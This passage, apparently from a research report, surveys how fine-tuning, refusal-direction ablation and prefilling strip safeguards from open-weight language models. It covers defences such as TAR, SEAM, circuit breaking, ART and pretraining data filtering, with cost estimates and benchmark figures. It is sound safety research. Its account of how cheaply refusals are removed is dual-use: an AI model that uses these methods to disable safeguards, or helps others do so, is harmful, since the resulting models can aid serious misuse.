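An attacker can also retrain the weights with the method the developer used to train the model, but on different examples. The weights vary continuously, like embeddings, so gradient descent can adjust them directly, and there are billions of them. As with deleting the refusal direction from the weights, the change lasts and the attacker can share the modified model.

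The best-known early demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which covered Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that the researchers retrained through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. According to Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, as few as ten adversarial examples were enough to compromise the refusals, for less than $0.20. The 2023 paper also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, though less, so a company that adapts a model to its own work may remove some of the safeguards without meaning to.

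The price of 20 cents leaves out the labour of writing the examples, and it doesn't make the margin on a fine-tuning service the same as on open weights. The customer never receives the retrained weights, so anyone else who wants to use the model has to share the account or repeat the training. The provider's screening of training data is a weaker obstacle. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that customers can get harmful examples past it by disguising them or mixing a few into harmless data. Doing so still takes skill and risks detection, and a person training a downloaded model faces neither problem.

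### Why a few examples are enough

Ten examples can undo a safeguard, even though pretraining involves trillions of tokens. One reason is that the model's knowledge is already in the weights, so the new examples only have to change whether it answers.

The mathematics of the loss provides a second reason. When the example answer contains token $k$, and the model gives that token probability $p_k$, the gradient with respect to the token's score $z_k$ is

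$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-1$$

Training pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives a low probability, because the push on a token's score is one minus that probability. If a model gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.001 after a harmful request, the push is 0.999, close to the maximum. Later in the answer, the model may already give each word a probability of 0.7, because refusal training has barely changed its predictions there, and the push is then only 0.3.

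The pushes on the opening also point in the same direction, because every example trains the model to start complying instead of apologising. Over ten examples, they add up to almost 10. The later pushes depend on the subject of each answer. If they point in unrelated directions, their combined strength grows only with the square root of the number of examples, reaching about 0.95 after ten. In this simplified picture, ten examples change the opening about ten times as much as any given later position, and refusal mostly happens in the opening.

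The same formula suggests why harmless data does less damage. The model already begins its answers to ordinary questions by complying, so $p_k$ is high and the push is weak.

A third reason is that the change can be small. Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals by deleting a single direction, so training doesn't have to reorganise the network to do the same. Models that spread refusal over more of the answer or more of the network might need more examples.

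### Tampering with newer open-weight models

Results from 2023 may not hold for newer models. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights each, including five that other researchers had hardened. They subjected each model to seven malicious attacks and two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. An automated search made 40 attempts to find the most damaging version of each attack on each model.

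They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with the stricter rubric described earlier. They also rejected any attempt that lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. Without this limit, the search often finds damaged models. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18% when the search maximised harmfulness alone.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special hardening, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack on average was fine-tuning on harmful examples that included a jailbreak, which scored 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples scored 0.82 when it changed all the weights. Training a small add-on to the weights instead scored 0.81 and takes less compute, so the attacker gains little by changing all the weights.

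Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, to an average of 0.35 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. Embedding attacks were comparatively weak on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which seems to contradict the near-perfect success that Schwinn and colleagues reported. The tests used different models, but the choice of judge probably also explains part of the discrepancy. An embedding attack that forces an agreeable opening can pass a search for refusal phrases and still produce an answer that the rubric rates as vague.

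Hossain and colleagues also attacked the pretrained versions of several models, which is close to the comparison needed to test whether refusal training leaves a safety margin after tampering. If it did, the chat model would end up less harmful than the pretrained model after the same attack.

For Qwen3-4B, the average score under malicious attacks was 0.76 for the chat model and 0.84 for the pretrained one, and the highest scores were 0.85 and 0.89. The Qwen3 chat models refused somewhat more often than their pretrained versions and gave poorer harmful answers. On this measure, the Llama 3 chat models were typically slightly more harmful than their pretrained versions, apparently because they gave better answers while refusing about as often. Chat training changes far more than refusals, so it is hard to say how much of the Qwen3 difference came from refusal training.

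In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no harder to tamper with. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. The study didn't cover the largest open-weight models. It measured compliance and apparent quality, but not whether the models' instructions would work.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. It also states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences against tampering can only make removal harder.

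### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

An attacker with more resources might go beyond removing refusals and train the model to be better at causing harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried both on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They trained a nearly finished version of the model with OpenAI's own methods for reasoning models.

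To remove refusals, the researchers made a "helpful-only" version of the model with an extra round of training that rewarded compliance. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general tests such as GPQA held up. This took only mild adjustment of the training, though the researchers don't report what this stage alone cost. They then tried to raise the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

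| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the tests before retraining | Substantial in one of four internal tests | None |
| Extra training | Expert and synthetic questions, with web browsing | 264 hacking puzzles, with a terminal and web browsing |
| Change in scores | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain on the hardest puzzles, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others | Equal or worse |

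Removing refusals had the clearest effect on the one biology test where the released model mostly refused. That model scored 0, while the retrained one beat the approximate expert score of 20%. On tests of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where refusals weren't the obstacle, the model still scored below the experts even after training on such problems. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool.

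In cybersecurity, the model had never refused the test questions, so anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to release. The extra training barely helped. The model managed its time badly, struggled with tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, and these general weaknesses remained after specialised practice. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, improved results by no more than four percentage points.

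In the study, removing the refusals worked almost completely, while adding ability took much more effort and produced modest gains. The main limit on the retrained model was what it had learned before the attack. These results agree with the smaller experiments, but they are weaker evidence of what an attack would cost, because the people who retrained the model had also built it and had better tools than almost any attacker.

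Comparing the retrained gpt-oss with other models helps show how much its release adds to what attackers already have. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what someone could get by jailbreaking a hosted model. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without any malicious training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could have done with them. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models in biology, sometimes by a small margin. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, in which the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

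The researchers also tested whether filtering biological material out of the pretraining data helped. They trained o4-mini, which did not have the same filtering, to stop refusing, and compared it with gpt-oss on biology. The two performed similarly, although gpt-oss had seen about half as much biological data. Filtering on this scale evidently did not cause a large loss of ability that an attacker would have to make up, though stricter filtering might do more.

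OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in either area, even after this training. OpenAI reserves that level for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Wallace and colleagues say a real attacker might do better, because their own training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not pretrain the model further on the documents that had been filtered out. Most of their tests were harmless substitutes for the steps an actual attack requires.

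The conclusion that removing refusals created little danger applies to one model from August 2025, gpt-oss, and depended on its limited abilities. Removing refusals would probably work on a more capable model too. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

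## Defences meant to survive tampering with the weights

OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals with little trouble but found it much harder to add abilities the model had never learned. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can therefore try to make the refusals hard to remove, or try to leave the model without dangerous knowledge so that an attacker gains little by removing its refusals.

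Enough further training can undo any of these defences, so what matters is how much each adds to an attacker's costs.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary refusal training improves the model as the developer releases it, and puts no constraint on what the model becomes after someone trains it further. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method published in 2025, tries to add that constraint. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write its objective as

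$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(f_{a(\theta)};\,y^{+},y^{-}\big)\Big]$$

Here $a$ is a simulated fine-tuning attack from a collection $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ are the weights after that attack. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked model prefers a harmful answer $y^{-}$ to a refusal $y^{+}$. In each round of training, the developer attacks a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will be less effective.

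In an invented example, two versions of a model both refuse 99% of harmful requests, but after the same simulated attack, one refuses 5% and the other 60%. Ordinary refusal training does not favour either version, whereas TAR's loss is much lower for the second. The aim is to find weights that fine-tuning can only slowly shift towards compliance.

A further term protects the model's usefulness. It penalises errors on harmless text, and also any change in the activations that harmless text produces.

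The simulated attacks have to resemble the real ones. Kuo and colleagues trained their version only against simulated fine-tuning attacks of 4 to 16 steps. Simulating an attack in every round also takes a lot of compute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison of defences for this reason, and because earlier evaluations had found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

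### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, also from 2025, accepts that an attacker will fine-tune the model and tries to make the result useless. It trains the model so that learning to give harmful answers also means getting worse at everything else. The central term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}(\theta)=\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;y^{-}),\;\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;y^{\text{ret}})\Big)$$

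where $y^{\text{ret}}$ is an ordinary, harmless answer. Lowering this cosine towards −1 turns the two gradients in opposite directions.

If $g_h$ is the gradient on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones, an attacker's training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$. This changes the loss on harmless answers by roughly $-\eta\, g_h\cdot g_b$. In an invented model with two weights, if $g_h$ = (3, 4) and $g_b$ = (4, 3), the cosine between the gradients is 0.96. A step with $\eta$ = 0.01 then lowers the loss on harmless answers by 0.24, so the attacker's training makes the model slightly better at ordinary tasks. If SEAM has changed $g_b$ to (−3, −4), the cosine is −1 and the same step raises that loss by 0.25.

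SEAM also trains the model to predict harmful answers badly and refusals well. The main term in its training loss protects against an attacker who follows the gradient on harmful answers, because moving the weights in that direction damages the model. An attacker who gets compliance some other way avoids this damage.

### Rerouting the activations

Representation rerouting, better known as circuit breaking, works on the activations that lead to a harmful answer. As O'Brien and colleagues describe it, the developer trains small add-ons to the weights with two goals. Harmless text should produce the same activations as before, and harmful text should produce activations perpendicular to the original ones. One way to write this is

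$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}}=\alpha\,\max\Big(0,\cos\big(h_{\theta_0}(x^{-}),h_{\theta}(x^{-})\big)\Big)+\beta\,\big\lVert h_{\theta}(x^{\text{ret}})-h_{\theta_0}(x^{\text{ret}})\big\rVert$$

where $h_{\theta_0}$ gives the original model's activations and $h_\theta$ the new ones, $x^{-}$ is harmful text, $x^{\text{ret}}$ is harmless text, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two goals. If harmful text originally produced the activation (3, 4), then (−4, 3) would satisfy the first term, since the dot product of the two is 0. Later layers that relied on the old activation would then find nothing of it.

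Rerouting is meant to disrupt the computation that produces a harmful answer, so in principle it can work even when the model doesn't refuse. For example, prefilling the opening of an answer makes a refusal unlikely, but the model still has to compute the rest.

However, when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the defence quickly stopped working, so an attacker wouldn't need to collect harmful examples. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training to provoke harmful behaviour and then corrects it. Adding it helped against some attacks on the prompt but performed about the same overall.

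### TAR and SEAM against ablation

The designers of TAR and SEAM assumed that an attacker would fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues instead tried two attacks that need no training. One deletes the refusal direction, and the other prefills the model's answer with one generic opening. They say no earlier work had tested these defences against either attack. They applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B and measured attack success on three public sets of harmful requests, using a judge model to classify each answer as harmful or not.

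| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
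| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

On BeaverTails, ablation raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. SEAM gave little protection on the other two sets, where the rates were within 4 points of those for the undefended model. This is to be expected from its objective, which makes following the gradient counterproductive for an attacker. Ablation doesn't follow that gradient, because it averages some activations and edits the weights directly.

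Prefilling did much less, but it used a single generic opening, which Struppek and colleagues found to be the weakest kind. Prefilling mattered more on smaller models. On a SEAM-protected Llama model with 3 billion weights, ablation alone succeeded on 41% of BeaverTails requests, and adding prefilling raised this to 80%.

In the ablation figures, Kuo and colleagues count a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. The versions differed in the location and strength of the edit. They report no matching control in which the unedited model also gets 96 tries, so repetition may account for part of the increase. To see how much a less thorough attacker could do, they repeated the count with fewer versions, chosen either at random or by how well each had worked on a separate set of requests.

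| Versions tried on BeaverTails | SEAM, random choice | SEAM, tested choice | TAR, random choice | TAR, tested choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 58% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 16% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 39% | 72% | 19% | 21% |
| All 96 | 73% | 73% | 26% | 26% |

A single random edit gains almost nothing against either defence. But one well-chosen edit of the SEAM model succeeds on 58% of requests, and an attacker can save that copy and share it. (A tested choice can still miss. On HarmBench, the single best-looking edit of the SEAM model succeeded on 8% of requests, while the best five succeeded on 90%.)

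With TAR, by contrast, the best single edit on BeaverTails reached 6%, against 5% with no attack, so nearly all of the rise to 26% came from making many attempts. This still makes more work for the attacker, who has to keep several edited copies and sort through their answers. On AdvBench, however, a single edit reached 30%.

How well TAR resists ablation on HarmBench is unclear because the paper's tables conflict. The main results give 33% for the full search, while the tables on small budgets give 77%. They can't both describe the same experiment, since five random edits already reach 52%. The AdvBench figures differ less, at 62% and 68%. Oddly, the TAR model answered 29% of the HarmBench requests with no attack, while the undefended model answered 7%. If 77% is right, TAR's advantage over SEAM on HarmBench is modest.

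TAR did worse in other settings. On Gemma 3 1B, ablation succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests despite the defence. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge and a different sample of BeaverTails, it succeeded on 83% of requests against TAR and 98% against SEAM. The 26% is therefore the most favourable result for TAR on the larger model, and is not a reliable measure of the method's strength.

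The separate test also covered fine-tuning, the attack that both methods were designed to resist. The attackers trained each model on mostly harmless data with some harmful examples mixed in. The attack succeeded on 76.6% of requests to the undefended model, 73.4% to the SEAM model and 50.4% to the TAR model.

Kuo and colleagues suspect that TAR gave better results because a model refuses better when it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After ablation, the activations for the two kinds of request stayed further apart in the TAR model than in the SEAM model, and they overlapped most in the undefended model. The ability to tell them apart can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found models that recognised harmful requests and answered them anyway. Kuo and colleagues' plots also show refusals of several harmful requests whose activations had moved in among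 those for harmless requests.

### What the defences cost ordinary users

A developer can make any model safer by making it less capable, so a defence's harm to ordinary use matters as much as the attack results. Kuo and colleagues tested the three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on a set of everyday instructions, where they measured how closely the answers matched reference answers and how often the model refused.

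| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy | Match with reference answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.0% | 31.6 | 0.1% |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 31.3 | 2.6% |
| TAR | 47.4% | 28.9 | 2.4% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The undefended model scores 43 points above that and the TAR model only 22, so the defence removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. On the version with 1 billion weights, TAR also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0.5% to 5.4%.

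Some of TAR's resistance may therefore come from general damage, because a model with less knowledge also gives poorer harmful answers. In the safety margin formula, this would lower the answer quality $q$ for the attacker. But honest users get the worse model too, while an attacker can download a competing model without the defence. Developers have little reason to release a model damaged in this way, which limits how much protection the method can give in practice.

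### Training against ablation

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence of their own, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It applies TAR's idea to a different attack. During training, the developer deletes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, choosing the version of the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. The developer then trains the model so that the edited copy becomes bad at producing them, by lowering

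$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}}=-\log \mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\tilde\theta}(y^{-}),y^{-}\big)$$

where $\tilde\theta$ stands for the weights after ablation and CE is the model's average error in predicting the harmful answer. The loss falls as that error grows. A second term trains the unedited model to keep refusing.

The paper's summary puts the resulting reduction in attack success at 10% to 20%. Its detailed results for Gemma 3 1B on BeaverTails vary more widely:

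| Defence | Ablation | Ablation, with ART added | Ablation and prefilling | Both attacks, with ART added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% |

The reduction is 16 to 44 points for ablation alone and 8 to 29 points when the attacker also prefills. After ART, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11% for the model without any other defence and from 3% to 9% for the SEAM model, but fell from 13.5% to 5% for the TAR model.

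On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR cut the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and that of ablation to 67%. An attacker who can choose would use ablation and still get harmful answers to about two requests in three. ART also trains against only one way of finding the refusal direction, and the work of Wollschläger and colleagues suggests that a model has other refusal directions. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a starting point and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

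Casper and colleagues note that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by outside researchers, even methods designed to resist tampering last several hundred fine-tuning steps at most. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes tests of several recent open-weight models with abilities close to those of the leading hosted models. Her team found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She would like developers to build tamper-resistant safeguards, but says it is unclear whether anyone will ever manage to.

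### Keeping the knowledge out

All of these defences leave the model with most of what it learned in pretraining, whereas filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous part. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the curation and filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

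The best evidence for this comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how their training data was filtered. The filtering was meant to remove material related to biological weapons while keeping the rest of biology.

Their filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched every training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive topics. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total. A small classifier, trained on documents labelled by experts and language models, then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every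 document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data.

The researchers tested the result with multiple-choice biology questions that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge showed no measurable loss.

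O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning each one for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this throughout. The researchers reported that filtering improved on circuit breaking and the other post-training defence they tested by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which undid circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

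The researchers also expected that teaching the model false information about the same topics would strengthen the defence, so they had another language model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

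### When the attacker supplies the information

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking was a better defence in this test, because a model with that defence struggled to use the abstract even when it contained the answer.

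Models with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks than models with only one, but no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

The seriousness of this gap depends on what the attacker gets from the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could also read it, so the model would add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because the hard part may be knowing what to look for. Human experts search the web for answers in their field better than novices do, and a model trained on a subject may likewise search better than one that wasn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would still give some protection against an attacker with a search tool, and it would apply to every user.

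The provider of a hosted model could use the gap to its advantage by training one filtered model and giving only trusted scientists access to a database of the missing material.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the published studies that removing an entire field of science can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, whereas filtering aimed at behaviour such as toxicity, or at narrow scientific topics, does not. Filtering made little difference in the comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, which shows that the details of the filter matter too. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attacking a system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

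### Filtered protein models

A more recent study by researchers at AISI and several other institutions gives less reason for hope about durability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model learns to fill in missing letters, and scientists can then use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect the protein. Developers usually publish these models with open weights, and several have removed viral proteins from the training data as a precaution.

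The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. In the largest model, leaving out viral proteins lowered the correlation on those proteins by 0.124.

Filtering mainly affected performance on viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest model, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost the same amount. Maiwald and colleagues cite work on text models that also found larger effects in larger models. If this trend continues, filtering will have a larger effect in the most capable models, where it matters most.

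Fine-tuning the filtered models on the withheld sequences restored their overall performance to that of the unfiltered models after at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre processor and cost $47 to $79.

In its summary of the study, AISI describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable" against fine-tuning. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had similarly found that fine-tuning existing biological models quickly restored the excluded knowledge in some cases. Even before fine-tuning, simple probes could detect relevant signals in the filtered models' activations.

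These results conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues less than they seem to. The protein models recovered after as many as 1.4 billion tokens, while the attack on the text models stopped at 305 million, so a longer attack might also have succeeded. Protein and text tokens aren't equivalent, though, and the tests measured different things. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and they measured how well a model predicts viral proteins, not whether anyone could use it to cause harm.

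### Steps, hours and dollars

Ten thousand training steps do not necessarily make an attack expensive. Casper and colleagues warn that even an attack of thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars".

O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks and report a time of about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, but it isn't clear whether this covers one attack or all four. Maiwald and colleagues assume it covers all four and estimate that a single attack costs about $50, at $5 per processor-hour. If it covers only one, an attack takes about 34 processor-hours and costs about $170. These estimates put the cost of a training step at roughly 0.4 to 1.7 cents, which can be used to compare defences on models of about this size.

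| Defence | Attack | Result | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-training defences, as tested by outsiders | 500 steps of fine-tuning | Defence fails | $2 to $9 |
| Filtering, text model with 6.9 billion weights | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | Filter still holds, according to O'Brien and colleagues | $43 to $170 |
| Filtering, protein model with 3 billion weights | Fine-tuning on the withheld data | Performance recovers | $47 to $79 |

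Ablation costs about as little as the first row, though a search through dozens of edits to get past TAR would cost more.

The sources disagree about the second row. Maiwald and colleagues cite 10,000 steps as the number needed to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted that many. The $50 is therefore the price of restoring the knowledge by the first account, but only a lower limit by the second. The attack also took longer than the "minutes" that Casper and colleagues mention. It ran for at least four hours on two processors, although an attacker could rent more processors and finish sooner.

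Counting only computing costs, post-training defences have shown a margin of a few dollars, and filtering has shown a margin of tens of dollars to somewhat over a hundred. The ratio between them is large, as O'Brien and colleagues say, but both amounts are small. The earlier example, which used invented figures, put the cost of restoring filtered knowledge at $50,000, several hundred times the published computing costs. If 10,000 people shared a restored copy, even $170 would come to less than 2 cents each.

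Labour and data would cost more than processors. At the $150 an hour used in the earlier example, a week of an expert's time costs $6,000, about 35 times the highest computing estimate. Both teams already had their training data. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of scientific documents, and Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding suitable sequences out of their estimate. Maiwald and colleagues consider the omission reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant data is public, but caution that it may not be reasonable elsewhere. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the need for data would hold attackers back much.

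Tampering with larger models would cost more. If the cost per token grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same 10,000 steps on a text model with 70 billion weights would cost roughly $430 to $1,700. The pattern was similar in the protein study, where a model 4.6 times larger cost three to six times as much to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because these models take substantial computing and expertise to fine-tune or even to run.

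The protein study points to another way to make tampering harder. Filtering out data on a group of viruses mostly affected predictions about that group, and the models did not infer the missing knowledge from data on other groups. An attacker therefore needs the withheld data itself, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models. That would help only for data that isn't already public.

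## What tests on open weights show about models behind an API

Someone who can only prompt a hosted model can't delete its refusal direction or retrain it, so the ease of doing either to open weights may be irrelevant to the risk that person poses. But it could be a warning if refusals that are so easy to remove by tampering can also be bypassed with the right prompt.

### Tampering as a stress test

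Developers mostly look for harmful behaviour by trying prompts, but they can't try them all, because a modern vocabulary allows more 20-token strings than there are particles in the known universe. The worst answer testers find is therefore only a lower bound on what a user could get.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose applying the engineering concept of a factor of safety to model testing. Developers would test a model under attacks more severe than any its users can mount, so they would use tampering attacks even on a model that the public can only prompt.

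To test this, the researchers used two sets of models, all based on Llama 3 8B. The larger set had 65 models trained by unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress a model's existing knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. These were eight snapshots from each of eight methods, including circuit breaking and TAR, plus one extra TAR model published by that method's designers. The smaller set, which concerned refusals, had nine models: the original Llama 3 8B, seven versions that others had trained to refuse more robustly, and one that someone had retrained to comply with everything.

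Each model faced 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt: two text searches guided by gradients, a search for fluent text, a search run by another language model, and a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model: one altered the vectors for the input tokens, one altered later activations, one removed some of the weights, one fine-tuned the model on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it in different ways to bring back the suppressed behaviour.

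The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, for the best snapshot of four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
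| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR held up best, but its model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original, and its writing was often not fluent. Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points for every method that had kept the model useful. Che and colleagues say this took no more than 16 training steps, although their appendix also lists some runs of 25 and 50. A single step recovered over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

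### How well tampering predicted prompt attacks

Each model in the larger set has 11 results, one for each attack, so it can be plotted as a point in 11 dimensions. The points would lie along a line if all the attacks exploited one weakness, and would spread out in all 11 directions if the attacks had nothing in common. Che and colleagues found that three directions accounted for 89% of the variation, which suggests that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

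However, a large part of the variation lay along the most important of these directions, which mainly separated the two targeted kinds of fine-tuning from everything else, including the prompts. For the nine refusal models, three directions explained 96% of the variation, but a high figure is less surprising there because nine points can vary in at most eight independent directions.

The researchers then tested whether tampering could predict the success of prompt attacks left out of the prediction. Four kinds of tampering correlated with the success of the best prompt attack across the 65 models: altering the input vectors, altering later activations, removing weights and fine-tuning on harmless text. When the researchers predicted the success of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 if all four were prompt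 attacks and 0.83 if some could be tampering attacks. Tampering did not help predict the average success of prompt attacks.

Targeted fine-tuning was a poorer predictor but gave a useful upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would do. The better of its two forms matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI also supplied a private attack, hidden from the researchers who had built the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models.

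The results for refusals are weaker. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, and the ninth already complied with everything. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with that of prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to be sure. Che and colleagues also tried a private attack by the security company Haize Labs that runs over several turns of conversation. Its success did correlate with that of tampering, but tampering generally wasn't stronger. Tampering therefore failed as an upper estimate for the kind of attack closest to what a determined user of a hosted model would try.

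All of these figures are based on 65 models that are mostly successive snapshots of eight training runs, so they are far from independent, and every one comes from the same 8-billion-weight model. Tampering was also a poor predictor of how the models would do on a different set of biology questions from AISI.

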